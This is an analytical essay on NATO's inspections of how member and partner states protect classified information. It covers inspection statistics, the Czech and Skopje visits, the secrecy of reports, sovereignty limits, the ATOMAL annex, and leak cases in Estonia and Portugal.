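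Some apparent breaches would turn out to be lawful. For example, a contractor's employee may keep using a personal clearance for up to 12 months after it expires if the authority has begun to renew it. Inspectors who find an expired clearance in a company's records therefore have reason to ask whether the renewal started in time.

Contractors receive the least supervision at NATO RESTRICTED, where NATO does not require a facility clearance, although some states do. Where national law gives the security authority no role, the organisation that placed the contract has to ensure that the company follows the security clause. That organisation may know little about security, and it also wants the work finished on time.

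### What a national authority's figures can show

A national authority can add up its clearances, inspections and reported incidents every year, and NATO's inspectors could use these totals to decide where to look. Suppose 80 of the organisations an authority supervises hold COSMIC TOP SECRET or ATOMAL documents. To visit all 80 within 24 months, it needs an average of 40 inspections a year. If it reports 37 inspections one year and 35 the next, it has missed at least 8 organisations. NATO's inspectors may have covered a few of those themselves. To check which organisations were visited, they would need the authority's list of names and dates, since even a total of 80 inspections could include repeat visits.

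The other 520 organisations have no fixed inspection interval. If the authority inspects 65 of them a year, each waits eight years on average between inspections. This breaks no deadline, but a control officer could take up the post, neglect the records and retire before an inspection takes place.

The same approach works for clearances. Clearances for NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO SECRET can last at most ten years, so an authority with 30,000 people cleared at those levels has to renew or replace about 3,000 clearances a year to keep that number steady. If it completes only 2,000, either the number of cleared people is falling or some of them are working on expired clearances.

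Incident figures are harder to interpret. A rise in reported losses may mean that security has got worse or that staff have become more willing to admit losses. A low number of defects found by an authority is also ambiguous, since the country may be well run or the authority may be lax. NATO's inspectors could tell which only by re-inspecting sites that the authority had already passed.

Even then, the inspectors would need to visit many control points. If one in ten has a serious defect that the authority missed, and the inspectors visit five at random, they have about a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of seeing at least one such defect. They would need to visit 22 for a 90 per cent chance.

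## How an inspection is carried out and what happens to its findings

Paragraph 9(f) of the Council's policy sets no interval for inspections and does not describe what a visit involves. The best public evidence comes from two accounts, each only a few sentences long, by authorities that received the inspectors. The authority in Skopje described a visit in 2012, when its country was still a candidate for membership. The Czech national security authority recorded one in 2017, 18 years after the country joined NATO.

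### The stages of a visit

The two accounts cover the middle and end of a visit better than its beginning.

| Stage | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The office tells the national authority that it wants to come | Inferred |
| Programme | The two sides agree on dates and sites | Inferred |
| Team | The office sends one inspector or several | Documented: one in Skopje, a team in the Czech Republic |
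| Meetings with the national authority | The inspectors question the people who run the national system | Partly documented: the inspector in Skopje examined the authority itself |
| Site visits | The inspectors go to selected registries | Documented in both countries |
| Closing discussion | The inspectors give their first impressions | Partly documented: the authority in Skopje heard an initial assessment |
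| Report | The national authority receives a final report | Documented in the Czech Republic |
| Follow-up | The authority corrects faults, and the next inspectors look for progress | Partly documented in both countries |

It is fairly safe to infer that inspectors give the host notice and agree a programme with it, because they need its permission to enter a site and need staff on hand who can open the safes and find the records.

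The European Union has its own classified information and also inspects registries in its member states. When its inspectors visited the Czech Republic in 2023, the central registry helped the selected registries before and during the inspection, according to NBÚ, the Czech national security authority. Those registries therefore knew in advance that the inspectors were coming.

If NATO's visits work the same way, its inspectors see each registry after the staff have had time to tidy up. An official can update an access list in an afternoon. Hiding that a colonel read a document two months after a clearance expired is much harder, because the dates are already in the records and changing them would be forgery. Advance notice therefore weakens checks on a registry's present condition more than checks on its past.

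Some of the preparation happens between inspections. NBÚ reported for 2021 that an officer in the Czech central registry checks its ATOMAL documents every three months and keeps the records for NATO's inspectors. An inspector who arrives after three years should find 12 records.

The Czech authority also reports to the NATO Office of Security in Brussels between visits. Every year the central registry and the registries below it inventory their classified documents, and the authority sends the office a report on the result. NBÚ's *Zpráva o činnosti Národního bezpečnostního úřadu za rok 2024* (2025), its annual report for 2024, records that no foreign document was missing, incomplete or absent from the registers. The authority reported the same result, in almost the same words, for 2017 and several of the years in between.

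### Skopje, May 2012

In May 2012 a NATO team visited Skopje to review the progress of the Republic of Macedonia, now North Macedonia, in the Membership Action Plan, NATO's programme for preparing candidates. During the visit, which ran from 7 to 10 May, one representative of the NATO Office of Security carried out an inspection, according to the Directorate for Security of Classified Information's *Inspection visit by the NATO Office of Security (NOS)* (2012). NATO calls such a visit to a non-member a security survey, but the Directorate called it an inspection.

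The inspector examined the Directorate, which was the national authority, and registries in ministries and other state bodies. The aim was to find out how well the country protected NATO classified information and what had changed since the last inspection. The inspector's initial assessment was positive. The inspector also gave the Directorate additional documents on information security, which suggests the visit was partly a consultation. The results were to go into NATO's final report on how far the country had carried out its Membership Action Plan.

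The Directorate did not name the ministries, give the number of registries or list any faults. An inspector who spent one day at the Directorate and half a day at each registry could have seen at most six registries in the four days. That would have been enough to find out whether the Directorate's rules had reached the ministries, but not to search for individual missing documents across the government.

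The word "positive" needs some caution, because it comes from the body under inspection and describes a first impression, before any written report. A candidate government also had a strong incentive to publicise good news. But the Directorate probably did not invent the verdict, since it published the account in English, which NATO's officials could easily read.

The inspection result fed into the decision on whether to admit North Macedonia, which badly wanted to join. Inspections of existing members don't feed into a decision like this. Good security was not enough for membership, and the country joined only in 2020, after settling a dispute with Greece over its name.

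### The Czech Republic, June 2017

NBÚ's account of the 2017 inspection is three sentences long. In June, a team of inspectors visited four registries that handle NATO classified documents, and NBÚ received the final report in September. It did not publish the names of the registries or the result.

The Czech account attributes the team to NATO's security committee rather than to the NATO Office of Security. This may be loose wording, or experts from other member states may have joined the team.

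At the end of 2017, 50 Czech government bodies and companies had registries for foreign classified information, though some may have held no NATO documents. If all 50 held them, the four registries the inspectors saw were 8 per cent of the total, and seeing every one at that rate would have taken 13 visits. The central registry's own staff checked 14 of the lower registries that year and took part in eight of the authority's wider inspections at bodies that had a registry.

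The report took about three months. The word "final" suggests that Czech officials could comment on an earlier draft, though the authority mentions none. The EU was slower, and the authority was still waiting for the final report on a 2016 EU visit when it wrote its annual report for 2017.

The only evidence of what happened next is that the central registry used its own checks in 2017 partly to pass on what it had learned during "the international inspection". This was probably NATO's, because the EU's final report had not arrived. A review of a national system is supposed to work this way, with inspectors seeing a few registries and the national authority taking the lessons to the others. The central registry also issued a binding instruction to all registries on how to form reference numbers for documents, but NBÚ does not connect it with the inspection.

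The follow-up became harder because on 1 August 2017, between the visit and the final report, the Czech government moved responsibility for classified computer systems and encryption to a new cyber security agency. If the report contained findings on computers, the authority that received it could no longer act on them and had to pass them on.

The inspectors would also have had reason to ask how the authority followed up its own findings. It found faults in 32 of its 50 inspections in 2017, but none of the 50 was a follow-up inspection to confirm that an organisation had corrected earlier faults. The authority may have relied on letters or the next routine visit instead.

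In 2017 the central registry found problems with the lists of people allowed to see foreign classified information, and NBÚ reported the same problem for 2018, 2019, 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024. The registries at fault may have been different each time. In 2021 NBÚ also found that someone who was not on a list had read a foreign classified document, which shows why the lists matter. An inspector who read these reports together would want to know why seven years of corrections at individual registries had not removed the cause.

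The Czech reports also suggest how often NATO inspects. NBÚ mentions no NATO inspection in its accounts of the registries' work in 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2024. Unless it left one out, the Czech Republic went at least three calendar years without a visit, longer than the two-year cycle that the Security Bureau proposed in 1956. The pandemic probably explains part of the gap, since it also forced NBÚ to cut its own inspections to 17 in 2020.

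### Who learns of the findings

The report goes first to the national authority, which has to act on it. Within NATO, the Council's policy makes the office responsible for informing, "as appropriate", the Security Committee, the Secretary General and the Chair of the Military Committee, which brings together the members' chiefs of defence. Any difference that the office and a member state cannot resolve goes to the Security Committee.

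The words "as appropriate" give the office considerable discretion. It could send the committee every report in full, or a yearly summary that names no country. The 1952 rule simply required the Security Bureau to report the results of its examinations to the committee. It is not public whether the other members now see each report.

Other member states are more likely to hear about a finding that the inspected state disputes. Suppose the inspectors object to a ministry's computer system because it has run on an interim accreditation for four years, and the national authority replies that the remaining risk is acceptable. If neither gives way, the question goes to a committee of all 32 members, including those whose documents are on the system. If the authority had accepted the finding, the matter might have stayed between it and the inspectors' office. A state that wants to avoid embarrassment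 therefore has a reason to agree with the inspectors, at least on paper.

Both sides of such a dispute would be at the meeting. The state's representative may well be the head of the authority that the inspectors criticised, as Bulgaria's was for years, and the inspectors' director still appears to chair the committee. *Slovakia Hosted NATO Security Committee Meeting in Broader Format* (2025), a report by the Slovak news agency TASR, names Galen Nace as the committee's chairman, and NATO CI COE, the alliance's centre of excellence for counter-intelligence, names him as director of the NATO Office of Security. This arrangement ensures that the chair understands the case, but a state that thinks the inspectors were wrong has to appeal in a meeting run by their superior, although it has allies of its own there.

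General lessons can be shared much more widely than individual findings. The meeting that TASR reported, in Bratislava in September 2025, brought together representatives of more than 60 countries and organisations to compare ways of protecting classified information. No member would want its own faults discussed there, but the office could describe a common fault without naming any country that had it.

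Paragraph 9(f) sets no deadline for correcting a fault, no scale of grades and no penalty. NATO may set deadlines in unpublished instructions, or the inspectors may write them into each report. The "positive" from Skopje is the only verdict in the two national accounts, and there is no evidence that it was a grade on a fixed scale.

National authorities have more power over the organisations they supervise. According to NBÚ, Czech proceedings for breaches of the law on classified information ended in 26 fines and five reprimands in 2024. The fines totalled 127,000 koruna (about 5,000 euros), so they probably matter more as formal findings of fault than as financial penalties.

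### The argument over secrecy

NATO has two good reasons not to publish inspection reports. The first is that a spy could learn from them which registries are badly guarded. The danger is greatest until the state corrects the fault, and some faults take years to correct, such as an old building that cannot support the weight of proper safes.

The second reason for keeping reports confidential is that inspectors learn most from officials who admit what is wrong. Suppose the head of a national authority knows that one ministry has stopped keeping its registers properly. If the report will stay confidential, the head can use the visit to seek NATO's support against a powerful minister. But it is safer to suggest that the inspectors visit a different ministry if the findings will soon be in the newspapers. Publication could therefore make the reports more reassuring while security gets worse.

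An official may fear an ally's reaction more than a newspaper's, because an ally can stop sending documents. The candour argument could therefore also justify keeping reports from the other members, which would defeat the purpose of a common inspection.

Members disagree about how much is safe to publish. Bulgaria's State Commission on Information Security (SCIS) classifies its annual report as Confidential because it contains summary data on how the national system works. According to SCIS's *Annual report on the overall activity on the status of the protection* (2017), the report for 2016 gave special attention to the country's obligations to NATO and the EU. Three parliamentary committees considered it, the National Assembly adopted it unanimously, and the public got an unclassified summary. Elected politicians could at least question the officials responsible.

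The Czech authority, NBÚ, publishes far more about its own inspections. It names the organisations it visited and lists the faults it found separately, without linking the two. In 2018 it found that the head of a registry and their deputy had no clearance certificates. Its list for 2019 includes a lost classified document and others that still existed although records showed them as destroyed. NBÚ also publishes totals, which cover Czech classified information as well as NATO's.

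| Year | Inspections by the Czech authority | Inspections that found faults | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 2018 | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| 2019 | 46 | 35 | 76% |
| 2020 | 17 | 11 | 65% |
| 2021 | 50 | 43 | 86% |
| 2023 | 84 | 41 | 49% |
| 2024 | 87 | 49 | 56% |

These figures do not prove that Czech security improved after 2021, because the authority visits different organisations each year and counts a badly completed form as a fault in the same way as a lost document. But a member of parliament can use the figures to ask sensible questions, such as why nine inspections in ten found something wrong in 2018. They would be of little use to a spy, because they show that some Czech registry broke a rule but not which one.

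That protection gets weaker as the number of sites falls. In 2020 the Czech authority, NBÚ, inspected only four state bodies and named all of them, so a reader had a fair chance of guessing which one was responsible for a given fault. NATO's inspectors visited four Czech registries in 2017. If NBÚ had published the registries' names with a list of faults, it would have come close to revealing the findings for each registry.

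NATO does release some criticism of its own bodies. For example, the International Board of Auditors for NATO's (2025) report on the 2024 accounts of the NATO Communications and Information Organisation is stamped as publicly disclosed. But revealing an accounting error seldom helps anyone steal a document, so the report is a weak precedent for publishing the findings of security inspections.

The aftermath of the 2017 inspection of the Czech Republic shows most clearly how secrecy prevents outsiders from judging an inspection's effects. At the end of that year, NBÚ's leaders decided to fundamentally change how it inspected Czech organisations, and they expected to carry out fewer inspections. The number fell from 50 to 30 in 2018. NBÚ gave no reason for the decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether NATO's inspectors recommended the change, opposed it or never discussed it, or whether NBÚ corrected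 any faults the inspectors had found at the four registries.

NATO could reduce this problem without publishing the reports. For each visit it could release the month, the number of sites inspected, the number of recommendations and how many of them the state had carried out a year later. The Czech authority has already published the month and the number of sites for 2017. If a state had carried out 11 of 14 recommendations, its parliament could ask about the other three in a closed session, and the published figures would not tell a spy where to look.

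Such a count would encourage national authorities to press the inspectors for recommendations that were easy to carry out. NATO could limit this by counting serious recommendations separately and letting only the inspectors decide which ones were serious. There is a strong case for keeping site names and uncorrected faults secret, but a much weaker one for these totals, which would reveal little that an official might be tempted to hide.

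## How sovereignty limits the inspectors, and where NATO has more leverage

NATO's inspectors can report a fault to a member state and check for it again on their next visit, but they can't order anyone to correct it. They also can't inspect some parts of a member's security arrangements. The alliance can ask more of states that want to join it or to receive its documents. The United States can do the same with members that want its nuclear information.

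### What the inspectors may not examine

The Council's policy lets the inspectors check only the protection of NATO classified information. When a government releases one of its own documents to NATO, the copies it keeps at home remain national. The inspectors can follow the NATO copies through every registry, but they have no right to ask about the original in the ministry that wrote it, even though a spy could get the same information from either. This gap is smaller in a state that uses the same vetting staff, guards and computer rooms for national and NATO information, because anyone who examines the protection of NATO information also sees much of how the state protects its own.

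The inspectors also depend on the national security authority, which under NATO's rules is their point of contact and may direct them to other national bodies. This helps where several bodies share the work, as in the Czech Republic since a cyber security agency took over classified computer systems in 2017. But it also lets the authority under review influence which bodies the inspectors see. If it offers them the defence ministry and never the foreign ministry, they can ask why and record the answer, but they can't visit the foreign ministry uninvited.

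National law decides which ministers, members of parliament and judges may see classified information. There is a good constitutional reason for this, because if a government agency could refuse a clearance to an opposition politician, the government could choose who scrutinised its defence policy. But it also means that some of the people a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit may never have been vetted, and an inspector can't call that a breach.

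In NATO's process for managing risk to computer systems, officials identify threats and weaknesses, reduce the risks they can and decide whether to accept the rest. States may use this process or another, so an inspector can ask a ministry how it reached its decision but can't fault it for using a different method. Two states might store the same document on systems with quite different levels of risk, each with a valid national approval.

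Signals intelligence, which agencies obtain by intercepting communications and other electronic signals, has separate rules, so an inspection under the Council's general policy probably reveals little about how a state protects it. Agencies guard this intelligence closely because a target who learns of an interception can change codes or stop talking.

### What consensus means for a sanction

The member governments approved these limits, and any one government could block their removal. A member can also block a penalty against itself, because the Council decides by consensus. If the inspectors reported for the third time that a member's central registry couldn't account for its documents, and the other 31 governments wanted the Council to stop sending it more, that member could prevent the sanction by objecting.

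The other members can't get around this by removing that member first, because the North Atlantic Treaty has no procedure for suspending or expelling anyone. Circulating the decision in writing, as the acting Secretary General did with the 1980 security amendments, wouldn't help either, because a single objection would stop it.

The member would still have to explain to the other 31 governments why they should keep sending documents to a registry that loses them. To avoid that, it might accept a deadline or an extra inspection, which the Council could then adopt with the member's consent. Consensus therefore allows pressure, and even penalties that the member is willing to accept.

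Many governments probably admit inspectors partly because they can veto any consequences of the findings. The veto gives the findings less force, but if a majority could impose sanctions, a large member with many secrets might insist on narrower inspections or refuse them altogether.

### Sharing less with a weak ally

Under originator control, a member government can protect itself without the Council's permission by leaving a careless ally off the distribution list for its documents. Defenders of the present system can argue that this is the real sanction, and that no state can veto it.

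In March 2026 the EU decided not to disclose confidential data to Hungary because of a serious threat to European security, a Ukrainian broadcaster reported (Литвин, 2026, *Євросоюз обмежує доступ Угорщини до секретних даних*). Hungary and most other EU members also belong to NATO, so many of the same governments would face the same choice in the alliance.

The Hungarian case suggests that an organisation of sovereign states can withhold information from one of its own members. But the EU's rules and institutions differ from NATO's, and the reported reason seems to be distrust of the Hungarian government more than criticism of its registries. The case isn't evidence that a bad inspection report leads anyone to share less.

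The older American cases fit the claim better. Britain adopted positive vetting, and NATO's members tightened their rules in 1955, partly because the United States was withholding nuclear information. But hardly any other ally has secrets that the rest want so badly. Luxembourg, for example, would put little pressure on the United States by withholding its papers.

Withholding documents works better as protection than as punishment. In the invented example of 32 members that all hold the same document, leaving out the one careless member cuts the yearly chance of a loss from about 41 to about 27 per cent, even if that member never improves. This protects only new documents, because the careless member still holds everything the originator sent it in earlier years.

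Withholding information also hurts the originator. An air defence plan is of little use if the country whose airfields it relies on hasn't read it. The allies that most need to share information with a member whose security is weak, such as its neighbours, are therefore the least able to threaten to withhold it. They may send the plan anyway, despite the risk of a leak.

Outsiders will rarely learn how often officials withhold documents from a member state. An official who leaves one country off a distribution list has no reason to announce it, and the country may not know the document exists. This makes withholding a poor way to enforce rules, because a state can't respond to a penalty it hasn't noticed.

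### Candidates for membership

A state that wants to join NATO has much more to lose than an existing member. Any member can block its accession, and bad security gives them a respectable reason to do so. The candidate can refuse to let NATO's inspectors in, but that would damage its application. The inspector who visited Skopje in 2012 was contributing to a report on such an application.

Bulgaria arranged part of its government to suit NATO before it joined in 2004, when it did not yet have a vote in the alliance. It described these preparations at a conference in Ohrid, in what is now North Macedonia, in the summer of 2009. According to its State Commission on Information Security, Bulgaria had passed legislation, set up the responsible bodies in line with NATO's principles and minimum standards, and taken practical steps to meet the alliance's criteria.

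It is hard to say how much of this the inspections caused. Bulgaria also wanted to exchange secrets with individual countries, and its law required agreements for that. Candidates have to satisfy NATO on many other subjects at the same time. Poor inventories at some registries would be unlikely to make members turn away a country they wanted as an ally, and the candidate's negotiators presumably know that.

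### Partner states and the security survey

NATO also shares classified information with states that are not members and may never join. Its rules require such a state to pass a security survey before it receives any. The NATO Office of Security visits the country, examines how it would protect the documents and certifies it if the arrangements are good enough. Later surveys check that it still complies.

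The survey of a partner resembles an inspection of a member, but it takes place before the partner receives classified documents, which a member already has when the inspectors arrive. NATO can refuse to certify the partner, and even after certification, each originator can refuse to release a particular document. The partner can keep the inspectors out, but then it receives no documents. It has no seat on the Council, so it cannot block a decision about itself.

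On 19 November 2026 NATO and Moldova concluded an arrangement to protect the classified information they exchange, which NATO (2026) called an important milestone. Alexandru Musteața, the director of Moldova's Intelligence and Security Service, and Galen Nace, the director of the NATO Office of Security, signed it in Brussels. According to *Republica Moldova și NATO au semnat un aranjament pentru protecția informațiilor clasificate*, a report by the Moldovan news agency MOLDPRES, the arrangement sets standards for accessing, sending and protecting classified information. It also defines what each side's authorities are responsible for, and provides for cooperation and for investigating security incidents.

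The office has a different relationship with Moldova than with member states. Member states helped to write the policy that the office applies to them, whereas Nace, the office's director, signed with Moldova on NATO's behalf.

The arrangement sets common procedures for carrying out a general security agreement that Moldova and NATO signed 32 years earlier, on 28 October 1994. MOLDPRES mentions no security survey, and the signing of the arrangement is not evidence that Moldova has passed one or begun to receive documents under the new procedures.

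Moldova is neutral under its constitution, and its intelligence service says that cooperating with NATO respects this. But Moldova has contributed troops to the NATO-led force in Kosovo since March 2014, according to The Brussels Times' *Moldova signs classified information pact with NATO, balancing neutrality* (2026). Those troops have an obvious use for the force's plans and threat assessments, some of which are presumably classified. A state that isn't applying to join NATO can refuse a demanding survey more easily than a candidate can, so NATO's leverage over Moldova depends on practical needs like access to these documents.

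The power to refuse also has little effect if the allies don't want to use it. If they have political reasons to bring a partner closer, or need its troops quickly, the office could come under pressure to certify arrangements that are merely adequate. NATO doesn't publish its survey reports, so outsiders can't tell how strict a certification was.

### Nuclear weapons information

The main remaining source of leverage over full members is the agreement on ATOMAL information, which NATO's members concluded in Paris in 1964. It covers American information on nuclear weapons, such as their effects, their safety features and what an aircraft needs to carry them. Article V leaves the security procedures to other arrangements, but a Security Annex that is part of the treaty specifies who may inspect whom. The annex was classified until the Council released it in 1998. Utrikesdepartementet's *Avtal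 mellan parterna i nordatlantiska fördraget om samarbete avseende nukleär information* (2024), the Swedish foreign ministry's edition of the treaty, prints the annex in full.

The annex is much more demanding than the policy behind ordinary inspections.

| | Ordinary inspections | Inspections under the 1964 annex |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | None fixed in the policy | At least once every 12 months |
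| Written report | No deadline in the policy | Within 30 days of the inspection |
| Who receives it | The national authority, and NATO bodies "as appropriate" | The Secretary General, with a copy for the United States |
| Correcting faults | No deadline in the policy | The state reports what it has done within 30 days of receiving the findings |
| Unresolved problems | Go to the Security Committee | Go to the Council, with a recommendation to send a special team |

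The United States doesn't have to rely on NATO's inspectors. Every member that receives American atomic information must send the United States a report, through the Secretary General, by 31 March each year. In it, the member lists the documents received in the previous calendar year and where they went, certifies that someone has physically counted all the atomic documents it is responsible for, and explains any losses. American security teams may also visit the responsible agencies in member states to "examine and view at first hand" how they work. The annex refers to reciprocal visits but expressly gives this right only to American teams.

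It is also stricter about who gets access. Everyone must have both a clearance and a need to know, and the annex makes no exception for ministers or members of parliament.

Current practice may be less strict than the agreement's text. The version Sweden accepted in October 2024, after joining NATO that March, still gives tasks to the Standing Group, a body NATO abolished in 1966. The Czech authority holds ATOMAL documents, but its accounts of several recent years mention no NATO inspection. Later arrangements have probably relaxed the yearly interval between inspections. For instance, the Council's current policy lets national authorities inspect holders of ATOMAL information every 24 months. It is also possible that the Czech authority left some NATO inspections out of its accounts, or that NATO failed to carry them out.

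These rules reflect American law, as stated in the treaty. The United States shares atomic information under its Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and only if it determines that sharing will not be an "unreasonable risk" to its own security. It can limit how widely a document circulates inside a member state and which categories of people may read it. A member may not pass the information to another member unless the United States authorises it. Other members that contribute their own atomic information do so on the same or similar terms.

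NATO membership alone does not give a country access to American atomic information. Croatia joined in April 2009 and later signed the ATOMAL agreement, but in September 2013 it still could not receive this information. U.S. Congress' *Text of Agreement Between Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (2013) contains the message in which President Barack Obama approved the cooperation and made the required finding about risk. The message started a 60-day congressional review. Albania, which had joined NATO on the same day as Croatia, was not yet among the parties Obama listed.

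The delay shows that the United States can keep a full member waiting without asking the Council. It doesn't prove that anyone found fault with Croatian security, and the message gives no such reason. American law also makes a refusal easier to believe, because allies know that a president who wants to please them can't skip the finding or the review.

A member could in turn refuse to receive an American team, but that would break the treaty, and the United States could respond by sending it no more classified information. The member couldn't escape its duties by leaving the agreement either, because only a unanimous decision or a new agreement can end it. Even then, the member would still have to protect the documents it had already received.

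American leverage has limits too. Visits to a member's agencies still go through its national authorities, and the Council needs consensus before it can act on an unresolved problem. The United States also shares this information for its own benefit, since allied crews can't train to deliver American weapons without it. The more a war plan depends on an ally, the more the United States would lose by cutting that ally off.

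### Whether leverage falls once a state has joined

On paper, NATO has more leverage over a country before it joins than after. A candidate needs every member's approval. Once it joins, the other members cannot expel it, it can block any sanction in the Council, and its own officials sit on the committee that hears disputes with the inspectors. A government that hired registry staff to impress NATO could then move them to other work.

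The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether security actually gets worse after a country joins NATO. That would require comparing inspection reports on the same country from before and after it joined, and NATO doesn't release them. The Czech authority's annual reports show recurring faults long after accession, but they don't show whether the country did any better as a candidate.

Once a state is a member, its own interest in protecting NATO's secrets can partly replace the threat. Its soldiers depend on the plans staying secret, and the vetting that protects NATO's secrets usually protects its own as well. But the interest is not fully shared, because the state pays for the guards and bears only part of the damage when they fail. The interest is also strongest where the same people handle national and NATO secrets. A registry that holds only foreign documents has less support within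 its own government when budgets are tight.

The other reply is that members care about their reputation among allies. Bulgaria's experience gives this some support. In September 2008, four years after becoming a full member, it hosted the annual meeting of the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group. Bulgaria's State Commission on Information Security described the invitation as a gesture of trust. The following summer, 14 national security authorities, some from outside NATO, met with the NATO Office of Security at the Ohrid conference. The Commission reported that its work was highly praised there, particularly for setting up groups from several ministries to solve security problems.

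This is the Commission's own account, and hosts and guests at such events tend to be polite. Still, it suggests that officials who run a national system value the opinion of their counterparts abroad. That could matter a good deal when the head of an authority has to ask a finance minister for money, or explain to those counterparts why last year's faults are still there.

Reputation depends on what the allies can see. They can judge how well the Commission ran a meeting in Sofia, but they will learn about a neglected Bulgarian registry only if the Commission or the inspectors tell them, or if a document from it leaks.

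## Security failures in member states and what inspections could have found

NATO does not publish its inspection reports, so outsiders have to judge the inspections mainly by the leaks that become public. Three cases are documented well enough to use in this way. An Estonian official spied for Russia for 13 years, someone stole NATO files from Portugal's armed forces, and an Italian naval officer sold photographs of secret documents.

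Leaks like these can happen because a control is missing, which an inspector can often spot by comparing national rules with NATO's. In 1952, for example, France had no law for dismissing officials over their political opinions. Leaks can also happen because staff ignore a rule or work around a secure system. An inspector who reads the rules but doesn't watch the staff will miss this. The hardest failure to find is a trusted insider who runs the controls, because the controls may all work as designed and the records may be perfect.

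### Herman Simm in Estonia

Herman Simm, a former head of Estonia's national police, joined the defence ministry on 3 August 1995. The Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008* lists the posts he held there. From August 1996 he ran the service, and later the department, that looked after state secrets. From 1 June 2004, two months after Estonia joined NATO, he headed the ministry's security department and was Estonia's national security authority. He gave up both roles on 19 November 2006, became an adviser, and left the ministry on 31 March 2008.

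As the national security authority, Simm was responsible for exchanging classified information with NATO and the EU, and for issuing the certificates that Estonian officials needed to see that information. He also decided who could see which documents and managed the secure data link to NATO, according to *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* (Schmid and Ulrich, 2010), a *Der Spiegel* article that draws on NATO's classified report about the case. Much of his official work was looking for spies. He had to answer up to 60 questions about each clearance candidate, including whether the person had a weakness for cars or alcohol.

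Simm had worked for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, since the summer of 1995. He said an old acquaintance from the KGB, the Soviet security service, had blackmailed him during a trip to Tunisia. The Security Police thought he spied because he resented losing his police job and wanted recognition and money. NATO's investigators thought he might never have stopped being an agent. By all of these accounts, he was already a Russian spy when Estonia put him in charge of its secrets, and he was still one when the country joined NATO.

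The Security Police could prove that he had collected at least these classified documents for the SVR:

| Level | Estonian documents | Documents from other states and international organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 4 | 82 |
| Confidential | 1 | 247 |
| Secret | 19 | 33 |
| Total | 24 | 362 |

He also collected at least 2,908 internal papers that were not state secrets. According to Schmid and Ulrich, NATO's report put the number of NATO documents he passed on in the thousands. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because prosecutors had to prove their case for each document, while NATO's analysts had reason to assume he had passed on everything he could open.

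The SVR especially wanted information on encryption. In 2006 Simm also obtained a CD that had been handed out at a counter-espionage conference in the Netherlands. It contained details of double agents and the names of Russians known or suspected to be spying for NATO. The alliance's report called him the spy who was "most damaging in Alliance history". Estonian officials were calmer, and the head of the Security Police described the damage to communications systems as fragmentary. *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009) pointed out that the countries with the largest intelligence services carefully filter what they give NATO, which probably limited what Simm could betray.

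Counter-intelligence officers caught Simm, but Schmid and Ulrich say it is unclear what first made them suspicious. The Security Police opened a criminal case on 26 May 2008, and German and American agencies helped investigate. On 16 September, Simm's Russian handler broke the usual precautions by ringing Simm's mobile phone while the police were recording. The police arrested Simm three days later and found secret documents and memory sticks in his homes. In February 2009, a court sentenced him to 12 and a half years in prison under a plea agreement.

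*Estonian Spy Scandal Shakes NATO and EU* (Stark, 2008) reported that the NATO Office of Security led the investigation of the damage in Tallinn. NATO's classified report on the case ran to 141 pages. In 2009 NATO also withdrew the accreditation of two Russian diplomats at its headquarters (Associated Press, 2019). Two months after the arrest, Stark wrote that a search for other leaks in Eastern Europe and far-reaching changes in the handling of classified material were expected.

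### What an inspector could have seen in Tallinn

In an earlier check, before Estonia joined NATO, experts concluded that its system for protecting state secrets met the alliance's requirements. They presumably came from the NATO Office of Security, which surveys candidates. Simm ran the department for state secrets from 2001 until after accession, so he may well have hosted staff from the same office that flew to Tallinn in 2008 to investigate him.

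The experts' conclusion may have been correct within its scope. Simm photographed and copied documents, so the originals stayed where the registers listed them. According to the Estonian Security Police, he was careful in his daily work, punctual and demanding. Only 33 of the 362 foreign documents were at the secret level, the lowest at which registries normally have to account for documents, so even a perfect inventory would have revealed nothing about the rest.

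An inspector could still have seen from an organisation chart how much power Simm held. Simm controlled access to documents, their protection and the link to Brussels, and he also helped vet colleagues. The inspector could then have asked who checked Simm's own use of documents and whether that person reported to him. Splitting these duties would have given someone else a reason to notice how many files he opened, though it wouldn't have exposed him as a spy.

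The vetting had visible weaknesses too. When Simm joined the ministry, the law gave the Security Police ten days to complete a security check. They found nothing that ruled him out, and later checks raised no doubts. The KGB had left lists of its officers and agents in Latvia and Lithuania but not in Estonia, so a longer check might also have failed. But an inspector who read the law would have had good reason to question the ten-day limit.

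The Estonian authorities should have asked about Simm's wealth. He owned half a dozen properties and a collection of expensive paintings, and took frequent holidays, yet the authorities did not ask about any of it, as Lobjakas noted. His wealth was an ambiguous sign, however, because investigators could prove only 1.3 million kroons (about 83,000 euros) in Russian payments over 13 years, which would hardly have paid for all this. A NATO inspector would have had little basis for judging his finances, but could have asked whether anyone had looked at them.

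Simm also kept his top secret clearance for nearly 18 months after he stopped being the national security authority, including six weeks after he had left the ministry. He may have needed it while he was an adviser, but not after he left. Comparing the clearance list with the staff list would have shown that he still held it after leaving, though by then he had already done most of the damage.

Routine checks and counterintelligence investigations can produce very different findings in the same year. In 2008, the Security Police found no substantial breaches of the rules on protecting state secrets, yet they arrested Simm and completed an investigation of an officer in Afghanistan whom they suspected of sending classified information by unencrypted e-mail.

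### The theft from Portugal's general staff

In August 2022 the US embassy in Lisbon told Portugal's prime minister, António Costa, that American intelligence had found hundreds of NATO documents for sale on the dark web. The documents were classified secret and confidential, and NATO had sent them to Portugal. The newspaper *Diário de Notícias* revealed the theft in September, and Portugal Resident's *Hundreds of NATO documents sent to Portugal discovered for sale* summarises its account in English.

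The thieves appeared to have taken the documents from computers of the armed forces general staff, mainly those used by military intelligence and by a defence ministry directorate. Sources told the newspaper that staff had received and forwarded classified documents over insecure lines instead of SICOM, the military's own communications system. This exposed files that belonged on isolated machines to the internet, according to CPO Magazine's *NATO Documents Stolen in Breach of Portuguese Armed Forces*. The attackers reportedly used programs designed to search for such documents.

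The evidence here is weaker than in the Simm case, because most of it comes from unnamed sources and a preliminary investigation. NATO declined to discuss the matter. RTP Madeira reported that prosecutors opened an inquiry on 13 September and that parliament's defence committee arranged to question the defence minister behind closed doors. The governing party had earlier voted down requests for a hearing, arguing that a public political debate would be premature.

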